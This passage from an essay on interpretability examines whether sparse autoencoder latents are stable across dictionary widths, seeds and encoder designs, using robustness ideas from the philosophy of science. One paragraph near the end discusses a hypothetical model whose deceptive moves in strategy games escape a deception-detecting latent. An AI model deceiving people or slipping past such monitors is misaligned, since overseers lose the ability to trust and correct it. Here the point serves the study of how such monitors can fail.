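The choice between many-to-one and one-to-one matching matters less when the dictionaries have equal width. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used many-to-one matching between dictionaries of equal width. When they switched to one-to-one matching, the set of matched latents was about 98% the same. That result is little evidence that the choice is unimportant when widths differ, because splitting then makes several candidate matches likely.

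Other choices of rule make a large difference. Jedryszek and Crook trained autoencoders directly on images of handwritten digits, using three seeds. In one setting, 48% of latents had a partner with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Only 1.7% passed a stricter rule, which required a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to identify the same partner, both with similarity above 0.7. Training choices also mattered, as initialising and constraining the weights differently reduced the 48% to below 4%.

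A figure for how many latents "recur" therefore means little unless the matching rule is stated. Comparisons that use the same rule throughout are more trustworthy. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowered the share of stable latents for every autoencoder design they tried, but hardly changed how the designs ranked in stability.

### Persistence and reappearance probability

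Two measures use these rules to describe a single latent. Peng and colleagues call a latent *persistent* if it has a match in every wider dictionary they compare it with. Gerasimov and colleagues instead keep the width fixed and change the seed. They train $N+1$ dictionaries, choose one as the anchor, and count the number $X_i$ of the other $N$ that contain a match for latent $i$. The estimated *reappearance probability* is

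$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{N}.$$

They call a latent stable if this is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment, $N$ was 95.

The table gives an invented example of four latents from a dictionary of width 512, with a match threshold of 0.7.

| Latent | Best cosine at width 1,024 | at 4,096 | at 16,384 | Persistent? | Matches in 20 retrainings at width 512 | Reappearance probability |
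|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic text | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | yes | 20 | 1.00 |
| base64 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.58 | no | 20 | 1.00 |
| prefix "a" | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.95 | no | 19 | 0.95 |
| legal citations | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | yes | 1 | 0.05 |

The base64 latent appears in every retraining but splits as the dictionary widens, so a latent can have a reappearance probability of 1 and still split. The latent for "a" disappears at one width and returns at a larger one, as Peng and colleagues also found, and that single failure makes it non-persistent. Legal citations are too rare for a narrow dictionary to learn reliably, but every wider dictionary has enough latents to include them.

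Persistence across widths is also hard to interpret if a researcher trains only one dictionary per width, because each wider dictionary has a new seed as well as a new width. Either change could explain a missing match. Training several dictionaries with different seeds at each width would separate the two effects.

We can also generalise more readily from seeds than from widths. Seeds are random draws, so ordinary statistics applies. If a latent matches in all 95 retrainings, we can be 95% confident that it would fail to match in at most about 3% of further ones. Widths aren't a random sample, so we can't calculate in this way whether a latent that persists up to 131,072 would persist at ten million. For that we need a theory of what wider dictionaries learn.

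Peng and colleagues offer one. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features and that no atom always accompanies another. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the total of these shares for all atoms outside the $m$ most common. They prove that a dictionary of width $m$ contains a match for atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

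for some constant $C$, provided that the dictionary has the right sparsity level and its error is within a fixed factor of the best possible. Since $T(m)$ shrinks as $m$ grows, the same atoms then have matches in *every* such dictionary of width $m$ or more, including those that nobody has trained.

This is the kind of modal claim the definition requires, but the proof guarantees rather few atoms. If the atoms' frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the width. The simulations recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the proof guarantees.

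A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes atomic features exist, so it cannot be evidence that they do. It predicts that many latents will persist. When they do, this supports the theory to the extent that persistence would have been surprising without atomic features.

### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have studied this problem in other sciences. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, calls a hypothesis robust when several techniques with independent background assumptions support it. The hypothesis of weak neutral currents was robust in this sense because both photographs and electronic records supported it. Stegenga accepts that such support is valuable but thinks philosophers have relied on it too easily.

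Independence is hard to establish. Scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones, so agreement between them may only show that the calibration worked. Different methods can also agree on a false result. Stegenga cites a case study by Nicolas Rasmussen in which several ways of preparing samples for electron microscopy all seemed to show something that scientists now consider an artefact, though other philosophers have disputed Rasmussen's account.

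An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a candidate feature is either real or an artefact, and each of five detectors has a 90% chance of a positive result if it is real and a 30% chance if it is an artefact. Each positive result is then three times as likely if the feature is real. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{real}\mid E)}{\Pr(\text{artefact}\mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{real})}{\Pr(\text{artefact})}\times\frac{\Pr(E\mid\text{real})}{\Pr(E\mid\text{artefact})},$$

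where $E$ is the evidence. If the detectors are independent, five positive results multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$. Someone who began with even odds should now be 99.6% confident that the feature is real. If all five share one bias, so that they always give the same result, then the last four add nothing. The evidence multiplies the odds by only 3, and confidence rises to 75%.

Real detectors usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared bias makes all the detectors positive for an artefact, but their errors are otherwise independent. If each detector has a 30% chance of error overall, five positive results multiply the odds by about 6. Adding more detectors can never raise this factor above 10, because the shared bias alone would make them all positive for an artefact 10% of the time.

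Dictionaries of different widths resemble detectors with a shared bias much more than they resemble independent detectors. They usually have the same training text, loss and encoder design, and they all describe activations as sums of a few directions.

Varying the width may still be useful. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, proposes two rules that explain what such variation can achieve. Under the first, scientists who obtain a result with a new combination of components should become more confident that the result depends on each of them. Under the second, scientists who obtain the result *without* some component should become less confident that it depends on that component.

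One example is a model of predators and prey, which implies that a poison that kills both in proportion to their numbers will raise the number of prey and lower the number of predators. The first derivation assumed that prey cannot hide. Modellers later derived the same result for prey that can, so the result does not depend on that assumption. This gave them more reason to attribute the result to the core of the model, in which predators need prey to grow in number and predators reduce the number of prey.

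Lehtinen adds that the gain is negligible if everyone already expected the varied component to be irrelevant. The base64 case gives good reason to suspect that width affects the units, so agreement between widths is real evidence against artefacts of width. It is almost no evidence against artefacts of the loss, the encoder or the training text, because changing the width removes none of them.

The encoder deserves particular suspicion because it limits which concepts a latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. In autoencoders with the simple ReLU encoder, which replaces negative numbers with zero, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. Suppose a network marked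 three concepts by short, medium and long vectors in one direction. No flat boundary could isolate the medium vectors, because the side containing them would also contain the short or the long ones.

TopK encoders separate concepts by angle and use the same number of latents on every input, so they work best when all concepts need the same number of dimensions. But some concepts seem to need only one, while others, such as the days of the week, appear to lie on a circle and need two. In experiments with artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit their built-in assumptions, and concluded that different designs are not interchangeable.

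Agreement between a ReLU dictionary and a TopK dictionary is stronger evidence that a phenomenon is robust than agreement between two widths of either. If the two designs disagree, that counts less against robustness than a disagreement between widths would, because one design may be unable to detect what the other has found. Massimi similarly allows that a community may miss a phenomenon because it lacks the right methods.

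### Random networks as a control

Lehtinen's rules also suggest a more severe test, in which a researcher keeps the autoencoder but removes what the network has learned, instead of changing the autoencoder and keeping the trained network. If a result survives this test, it does not depend on the network's training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the randomized networks. They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on highlighted tokens.

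In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from the scrambled networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The test could still produce low scores, since scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

A latent can thus have a clear and accurate explanation even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. A latent for one word in a randomized network does track a word in the text, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned it.

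The latents did differ in a way that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while in the scrambled networks they mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that autoencoders have found learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

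Reappearance probability does better on the same test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy of it. Across a wide range of thresholds, the trained network yielded many stable latents, while most of the random copy's latents were unstable. Explanations of the random copy's latents could still score highly.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the shared-bias worry. Both sets of dictionaries had the same training text, loss and encoder. If those alone produced stable latents, the random network's dictionaries should have had them too. Recurrence across seeds must therefore depend partly on what the network has learned.

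But the control cannot detect artefacts that arise when the autoencoder's biases act on real structure in the network. For example, the "blue square" latent combines two directions that the network learned. If blue squares are common, nearly every seed could produce the same combination, giving it a reappearance probability close to 1. A random network might have no such directions to combine, so the latent could pass the control without matching any feature.

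### Evidence from neurons

To rule out artefacts like the blue square, researchers need a method that doesn't train a dictionary. The obvious choice is to study the network's own neurons, which have no adjustable width and no sparsity loss. Researchers had largely abandoned that approach because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, as Bricken and colleagues found, but several studies in 2026 have revived it.

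In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers this view as a working hypothesis. A famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

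In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promoted the token "John" for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software, where the token begins the program name John the Ripper, and one about the Gospels, where it names the author of the fourth. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off.

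Sparsity was once a reason to prefer dictionaries, but it no longer clearly favours them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), keeping only the most active 8% or so of the relevant neurons on each token raised one large model's loss by just 2.9%.

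inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. So larger models are sparser in proportion, and a full account of what they do on one token still gets longer.

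Other researchers are more sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Neuron studies are more independent of dictionary studies than a test on a dictionary of another width would be, but they aren't completely independent. They examine the same kinds of network on similar texts, and they often use language models to write and score explanations, a step that Heap and colleagues found too lenient. Tigges and colleagues take the sensible precaution of comparing neurons with random directions.

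The larger difficulty is finding a claim that the two methods could agree on. Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent evidence from incongruous evidence, which comes from different techniques in different terms and can't be compared without further assumptions. Dictionaries and neurons give incongruous evidence. They are also rival answers to the question of which units make up the network, because Cammarata argues that the neurons themselves are the right building blocks and that no second network is needed to untangle them.

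Different methods can agree about a phenomenon that either could reveal. The wider dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues separated digits from letters within base64, and the two latents had different effects on the next token. A researcher could look for the same difference in the neurons, without using a dictionary, and switch off the ones that seem responsible. If the predictions changed as expected from the latents' effects, a method that doesn't depend on dictionary width would have confirmed a distinction found only in wide enough dictionaries. Failing to find such neurons would be weaker evidence against the distinction, since the network might spread it thinly over many neurons.

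## Classes of inputs as the stable phenomenon

Dictionaries of three widths divided the base64 strings differently, but all seemed to cover the same strings. The stable phenomenon may therefore be that the network responds similarly to the inputs in a class, however finely a dictionary divides that class.

Massimi counts only events as phenomena, so strictly the phenomenon is what happens when the network processes a member of the class. The lawlike dependency is between membership in the class and the activation vector. For example, if a string is base64, the vector has some property that it lacks on other text. A dictionary supports an inference to this dependency if one latent or a few latents together are active on nearly all members and little else.

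### Precision, recall and F1

To score a latent against a class, count the members on which it is active (true positives, TP), the non-members on which it is active (false positives, FP) and the members on which it is inactive (false negatives, FN). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of the latent's activating inputs that belong to the class. Recall is the share of inputs in the class that activate the latent. F1 is high only if both are high.

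In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 words begin with L, 60 in lower case and 40 in upper case. A narrow dictionary has one latent for the letter, and a wide one has separate latents for lower-case and upper-case L.

| Latent | L words covered | Other words covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dictionary: any L | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wide dictionary: lower case | 57 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
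| Wide dictionary: capital | 36 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Wide dictionary: either of the two | 93 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The wide dictionary is worse at recovering the class with its best single latent (0.71 against 0.90), but slightly better with the union of its two latents.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a real pair like this in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier on the most useful latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent raised F1 sharply for L but made little difference for N.

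Allowing unions makes the test easier to pass, perhaps too easy. A wide dictionary has latents for many single words, so a union of three latents could perfectly cover the arbitrary class "cat, Thursday, seven". Choosing the latents on one half of a large class and scoring them on the other half fixes this. Latents for single words will miss the members that weren't used to choose them, just as a polynomial fitted through five readings of a melting point will probably miss the sixth.

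### Prefixes, cities and species

Peng and colleagues used this kind of split in an experiment with three hierarchies, but allowed only one latent per class. The first hierarchy contained the 200,000 most frequent English words, with 26 classes for the first letter and 216 for the first two letters. The second contained 69,182 cities, with a class for each of the 87 countries and six continents that had at least 100 cities. The third contained 123,495 species under both their scientific and English names, sorted into 499 groups from kingdoms to genera.

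They turned every name or word into a vector with each of two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, and passed the vectors through dictionaries of nine widths. For each class and width, they picked the latent and activation threshold with the highest F1 on half the data and recorded their F1 on the other half.

At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths, 65,536 or 131,072. Wider dictionaries also recovered more pairs in which a broad class and a narrower class inside it each had their own latent. If widening a dictionary only split broad classes into narrower ones, F1 for the broad classes should have fallen.

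The worse scores of narrow dictionaries are weak evidence against the candidate. The experiment had 834 classes, so a dictionary with 512 latents could not have had a separate latent for each class, even if it had represented nothing else in its training text.

For the cities, Peng and colleagues embedded questions such as "what continent is Nairobi in" rather than the bare names. Without such a question, dictionaries of every width failed to reveal the continent reliably. The network therefore responds alike to African cities when the input includes a question about their continent, and any statement of the phenomenon has to include this condition, much as a melting point has to be stated for a given pressure.

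### The prefix "a"

The letter "a" is an example of what can happen to one class between the narrowest and widest dictionaries. The next table gives the recall of several latents from the Gemini dictionaries on held-out words with four prefixes.

| Width | Latent | "ah" (70 words) | "ab" (339) | "ap" (292) | "as" (456) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | general "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | general "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
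| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | general "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ah" | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Across the four prefixes combined, the general latent covers about 96% of the 1,157 words at width 512, 37% at 2,048 and 96% at 131,072. By the one-latent standard, the class disappears at 2,048 and is present again at 131,072.

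The class never disappears by the union standard. At width 2,048, the four latents together cover at least 982 of the words, or about 85%, and more if the general latent picks up words that the specific ones miss. So whether this class is robust across width depends partly on whether the procedure for reading a dictionary allows a few latents to represent a class together. Massimi's account does not require a single latent. She asks whether a community can infer the dependency from its data, which need not contain one item for each phenomenon.

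### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with an analogy in which the network's own features are atoms and a latent whose direction mixes several atoms is a molecule. Suppose the network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "pet", "cat" and "dog". Its vector for any text about cats is pet + cat, its vector for any text about dogs is pet + dog, and the two kinds of text are equally common.

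If the dictionary has only one latent for this family, the best direction is (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6. The latent's activation is 3/√6 on either kind of text, and the reconstruction is pet + ½ cat + ½ dog, with a squared error of 0.5. Although the direction mixes pet, cat and dog, the latent is active on exactly the texts about pets.

With two latents, the dictionary can use (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. Each reconstructs its own kind of text exactly, with only one latent active. No latent now covers all the pets, although both directions contain "pet". With three latents, the dictionary can have one for each atom, so one latent again covers all the pets.

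In the example as it stands, two latents already have no error, so there is no reason to prefer three. Three become preferable when the strengths vary. For a text whose vector is pet + ½ cat, the (pet + cat)/√2 latent alone gives ¾ pet + ¾ cat, an error of 0.125, while separate latents for "pet" and "cat" give no error. In proving their theorem about hierarchies, Peng and colleagues accordingly assume that the strengths of parents and children take a wide range of combinations.

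The real directions fit this account. When Peng and colleagues wrote the narrower dictionaries' directions as sums of directions from the widest one, the general latent at width 512 was 0.91 of "a" plus small amounts of the two-letter prefixes. At width 2,048, the "ab" latent was 0.85 of "ab" plus 0.36 of "a". But this method treats the widest dictionary's latents as atoms, so it cannot show that they are. An even wider dictionary might split them.

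Similarity between directions is a less circular test, because molecules that share an atom should have similar directions, while separate atoms need not. Among the latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 at width 32,768 to 0.01 at width 131,072. The sparsity level also changed between those widths, so the increase in width may not explain the whole drop.

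Molecules also explain why some classes in narrow dictionaries should disappear in wider ones. One latent at width 4,096 was active on text about transforming things, on electrical transformers and on the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which concerns the Transformers toys and films. In the widest dictionary, these uses had separate latents. The inputs that activated the narrow latent form a class, but they share little beyond a similar word or a loose association, so the set of inputs that activate a latent is at best a candidate for a class that the network treats alike.

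A strict sparsity level can also cause splitting because, as with the blue square, it can favour one combined latent over two separate ones. Peng and colleagues had allowed 32 active latents at the four smallest widths but 128 at the two largest. When they retrained the dictionaries of widths 512, 4,096 and 32,768 with 128 active latents, the dip for "a" vanished. They did not retrain the dictionary of width 2,048, the case in the table, so the control covers only widths on either side of it. The result still suggests that a claim about "a" words can be robust across widths even by the one-latent standard, provided that the range includes only dictionaries with enough active latents.

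### Rewriting a parent and its child

Classes may also be firmer than directions for a mathematical reason. Let $a_i$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as the prefix "a", and $a_j$ that of a child, such as "ab". Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be their strengths on some input, neither of them negative. The two features contribute $z_i a_i + z_j a_j$ to the activation vector. Adding $\lambda z_j a_i$ and subtracting it again changes nothing, so

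$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

The right-hand side describes the same vector with a different direction for the child and a different strength for the parent. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, both features are still present on exactly the same inputs. The child's strength is unchanged. The parent's new strength is positive wherever the old one was, and zero wherever the old one was zero, because the hierarchy ensures that the child is absent there too. If "ab" could occur without "a", the parent's new strength would be positive on an input where the parent was absent.

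We can check this numerically with the earlier directions, (1, 0) for "a" and (0.6, 0.8) for "ab", and strengths of 2 and 1 on the word "about".

| $\lambda$ | Strength of "a" | Direction of "ab" | Sum for "about" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8) |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | (0.1, 0.8) | 2.5(1, 0) + (0.1, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8) |
| 1 | 3 | (−0.4, 0.8) | 3(1, 0) + (−0.4, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8) |

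On "apple", where "ab" is absent, the strength of "a" stays at 2 throughout. These descriptions all have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active latents. Two dictionaries could therefore have different directions for "ab" even though their "ab" latents are active on the same words, those that begin with "ab". In such a case, the class of words is a better candidate for a phenomenon than the direction.

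But if $\lambda$ is negative, the same algebra can stop a latent from activating on some members of its class. With $\lambda = -2$, the strength of "a" on "about" falls to 0 and the direction of "ab" becomes (2.6, 0.8), which reconstructs the word on its own. The general latent is now inactive on "about", even though the word belongs to its class. Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*, because the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction.

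They also prove that a penalty on activity encourages absorption, much as it favours a latent for blue squares. If the directions are perpendicular and the strengths are exactly 1, full absorption cuts the activity on an input with both features from 2 to 1, or to about 1.41 when every direction must have length 1.

Peng and colleagues exclude negative values of $\lambda$ by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent. If the parent's strength on some word were 0.5 and the child's were 1, then $\lambda = -2$ would require a parent activation of −1.5, and activations can't be negative. The dispute therefore depends on how freely strengths vary in real networks and how heavily training penalizes activity. A little variation is not enough to exclude negative values. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary in a simulation, its latent was only weakly active alongside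 the child (0.22 when both strengths were 1) and was inactive when the parent's strength was 0.75.

### Latents that miss their own members

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents. One latent seemed to stand for words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the direction for S as the general latent's was, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction.

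They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives average rates of up to about 0.35 in one broad set of dictionaries.

This need not contradict the finding that wider dictionaries recover classes better, because the two measurements differ. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a latent that is active on 95% of the tokens that begin with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. If it is active on nothing else, its F1 is 0.97. A latent can therefore have a high F1 and still have many strange exceptions, and the general "a" latent at width 131,072 did miss 5% of the "ab" words and 7% of the "ap" words. Peng and colleagues also raised the number of active latents as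 they widened their dictionaries, which should reduce absorption.

A union of latents can recover every S word, but only if a researcher adds the latent for "short" and one for each other exception. The union then begins to resemble the list of single words that the held-out test was meant to exclude. A simple classifier trained directly on Gemma's activations recovered the first letter better than the best latent of any dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested. So the class can be easy to find in the activations even if a dictionary divides it awkwardly among latents.

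First letters are convenient because it is clear which words belong to the class. For most latents, we don't have a known class of inputs to test against. To test such latents, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short passages that activated a latent and had a language model write ten similar ones. They then measured the latent's *sensitivity*, the share of the new passages that activated it.

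In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. It also fell with width in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including one meant to reduce the problems of widening. At a fixed width, sensitivity was higher when more latents could be active, which agrees with the evidence from prefixes.

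The fall is modest, and the averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rarely active and those that often stopped responding when a passage was cut short. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller of those two widths and 79% at the larger, so the comparison covers only the more consistently active latents in each dictionary. Some latents still did badly despite excellent interpretability scores. Of 1,347 such latents, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages.

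Some new passages may have failed to activate a latent because they were not similar enough to its known examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues mixed these passages with ones that did activate the latent. Human judges, who did not know which were which, rated 79% of the non-activating passages and 83% of the activating ones "indistinguishable" from the known examples.

That result rules out careless writing by the language model, but it doesn't show that the latents' gaps are arbitrary. Judges would probably also have failed to distinguish base64 strings that encode readable text from those that don't, but one of the latents that Bricken and colleagues studied separated the two. A latent with low sensitivity may miss some members of its class, or it may cover a narrower class that people have not recognised. The measure also doesn't show whether other latents covered the missing passages.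 The result is stronger evidence against the idea that each class has one reliable latent than against the classes themselves.

### Does the class belong to the data or to the network?

A more basic objection is that a dictionary might recover classes of text that have no special place in the network. The online post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives a thought experiment in which a language model trains on text that excludes Wikipedia, and a sparse autoencoder then trains on that model's activations on text that includes it. The dictionary will probably contain a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, because that helps reconstruct the activations. But the model cannot have learned a dedicated direction for the format, which was absent from its training data.

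This model does respond similarly to Wikipedia citations in a weak sense, since similar texts tend to produce similar activations, even in a randomized network. If the candidate phenomenon required only this, it would be little more than the similarity of the inputs, so the class has to involve some similarity that the network adds.

By this standard, the three hierarchies are not equally good evidence. A city's name doesn't state its continent, so if the vectors for questions about Nairobi and Lagos share something that those about Lima lack, the network must have learned it. First letters are better evidence than they seem, because a language model receives each token as an arbitrary number, which doesn't show that "about" and "apple" start with the same letter. Rarer words are an exception if they are split into several tokens and share the first one. Genera are weaker evidence, since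 a species' scientific name begins with its genus. Running the same test on a randomized copy of an embedding model would show how much of each score the text alone can explain.

A dictionary's boundaries also seem to be fitted partly to its training text. Dorrell tested real dictionaries against conditions that an optimal one must satisfy. They passed on their own training text but failed increasingly on text that was less like it. However, Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different collections of text still shared many directions.

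Statistical tests can't settle the matter if their standard of reality comes from the data. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) examined the 512 most active latents in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With thousands of latents, some will match the labels by luck, so Enkhbayar gave each latent a *knockoff*, an artificial variable built to have the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own with the labels.

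A classifier then learned to predict the labels from the latents and the knockoffs. Each latent's score was the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent with no information about the labels is as likely to score below zero as above, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are flukes. Enkhbayar set the cut-off so that flukes should make up at most 10% of the selection, and 129 latents passed.

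Those 129 latents are "real" in that they carry information about whether a review is positive. A latent for legal citations would fail the test and could still match something the network uses, so the test does not justify Enkhbayar's description of the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation. The guarantee also covers only false discoveries, not missed ones, and it relies on a bell-curve approximation that suits the activations poorly because most of them are zero. Enkhbayar accepts that an association with the labels does not imply causal importance, so even the latents that pass may play no part in the model's own judgements.

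The difference could matter in practice. In a second example from *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a language model plays strategy games, and a dictionary trained on its activations has a latent for strategic deception. The model's deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, and it has no separate feature for strategic deception. The deceptive moves in these games just happen to lie close together in activation space. The latent might recover the class of deceptive moves with an F1 of 1, but anyone who used it to watch for deception outside the games would miss cases where the broader feature produced another kind of deception.

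## Causal effects on outputs as the stable phenomenon

A latent can cover a class of inputs perfectly and still have no effect on what the network does with them, as with the latent for strategic deception in the strategy games. A candidate based on causal effects avoids this problem. On this view, the stable phenomenon across dictionaries is how the output would change if someone intervened on what a latent stands for. A narrow dictionary may have one latent for base64 and a wide one may have several, but removing base64 from the activations should make the network less likely to output base64 characters, whichever dictionary a researcher uses to find it.

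Causal effects on outputs fit Massimi's definition closely, because some of her lawlike dependencies are causal. It is still unsettled whether researchers can infer the same causal dependencies from dictionaries of different widths.

### Ablation, steering and patching

On the interventionist view of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause a storm. Similarly, recording which texts activate a latent shows a correlation but not how the latent affects the model's outputs.

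In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) apply the interventionist idea to latents. They set one latent to zero and leave the rest of the network untouched, so any later change must come from removing that latent's contribution. They write this intervention as $\text{do}(z_i = 0)$, in Judea Pearl's notation.

Researchers call the operation *ablation*. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the latent's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction, ablation replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with

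$$\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

*Steering* instead adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the direction, which gives $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. *Activation patching* replaces activations with values from elsewhere, usually another input. For example, a researcher might copy the activations of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model then places Paris in Japan.

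Liu and Deng predicted the effects of latents from the network's weights, without running any text through it. They multiplied each decoder direction by the matrix that turns the network's final activations into a score for every next token, which gave a list of tokens that the latent should promote. They then ablated latents whose top tokens were related, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ablation changed the top token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating other latents of matching size at the same position changed it by 0.02 to 0.13.

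Some latents act mainly on attention, the mechanism a layer uses to move information between tokens. Liu and Deng identified these latents from the weights as well, and ablating them changed the next layer's attention many times more than ablating matched latents did. These latents may not promote any recognisable token, so a researcher who looked only at token scores could conclude that they do very little.

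### The same effect on one output but not on another

A small example shows why the choice of output matters. A narrow dictionary has a parent latent with direction (1, 0, 0). A wide dictionary instead has two children, with directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). On an input whose activation vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the parent's activation is 0.8, the first child's is 1, and the second child is inactive.

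| Latent ablated | Vector left over | Change in first coordinate | Change in second | Change in third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (0, 0.6, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| First child | (0, 0, 0) | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |

If the output depends only on the first coordinate, the two ablations have exactly the same effect. If it depends only on the second, ablating the parent does nothing, while ablating the child lowers the output by 0.6. The two ablations also have the same effect if the output depends only on the third coordinate, but only because neither latent contributes to that coordinate.

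Averaging over inputs can hide the difference. On the input (0.8, −0.6, 0), the second child is active, and ablating it *raises* the second coordinate by 0.6. If the two inputs are equally common, the children's average effect on the second coordinate is zero, as is the parent's.

The letter and digit latents for base64 are a real example. Base64 latents could have much the same effect on the total probability of base64 characters at every dictionary width. But the letter and digit latents will differ in their effect on the probability of a digit, and the narrow dictionary's single latent can't show that difference.

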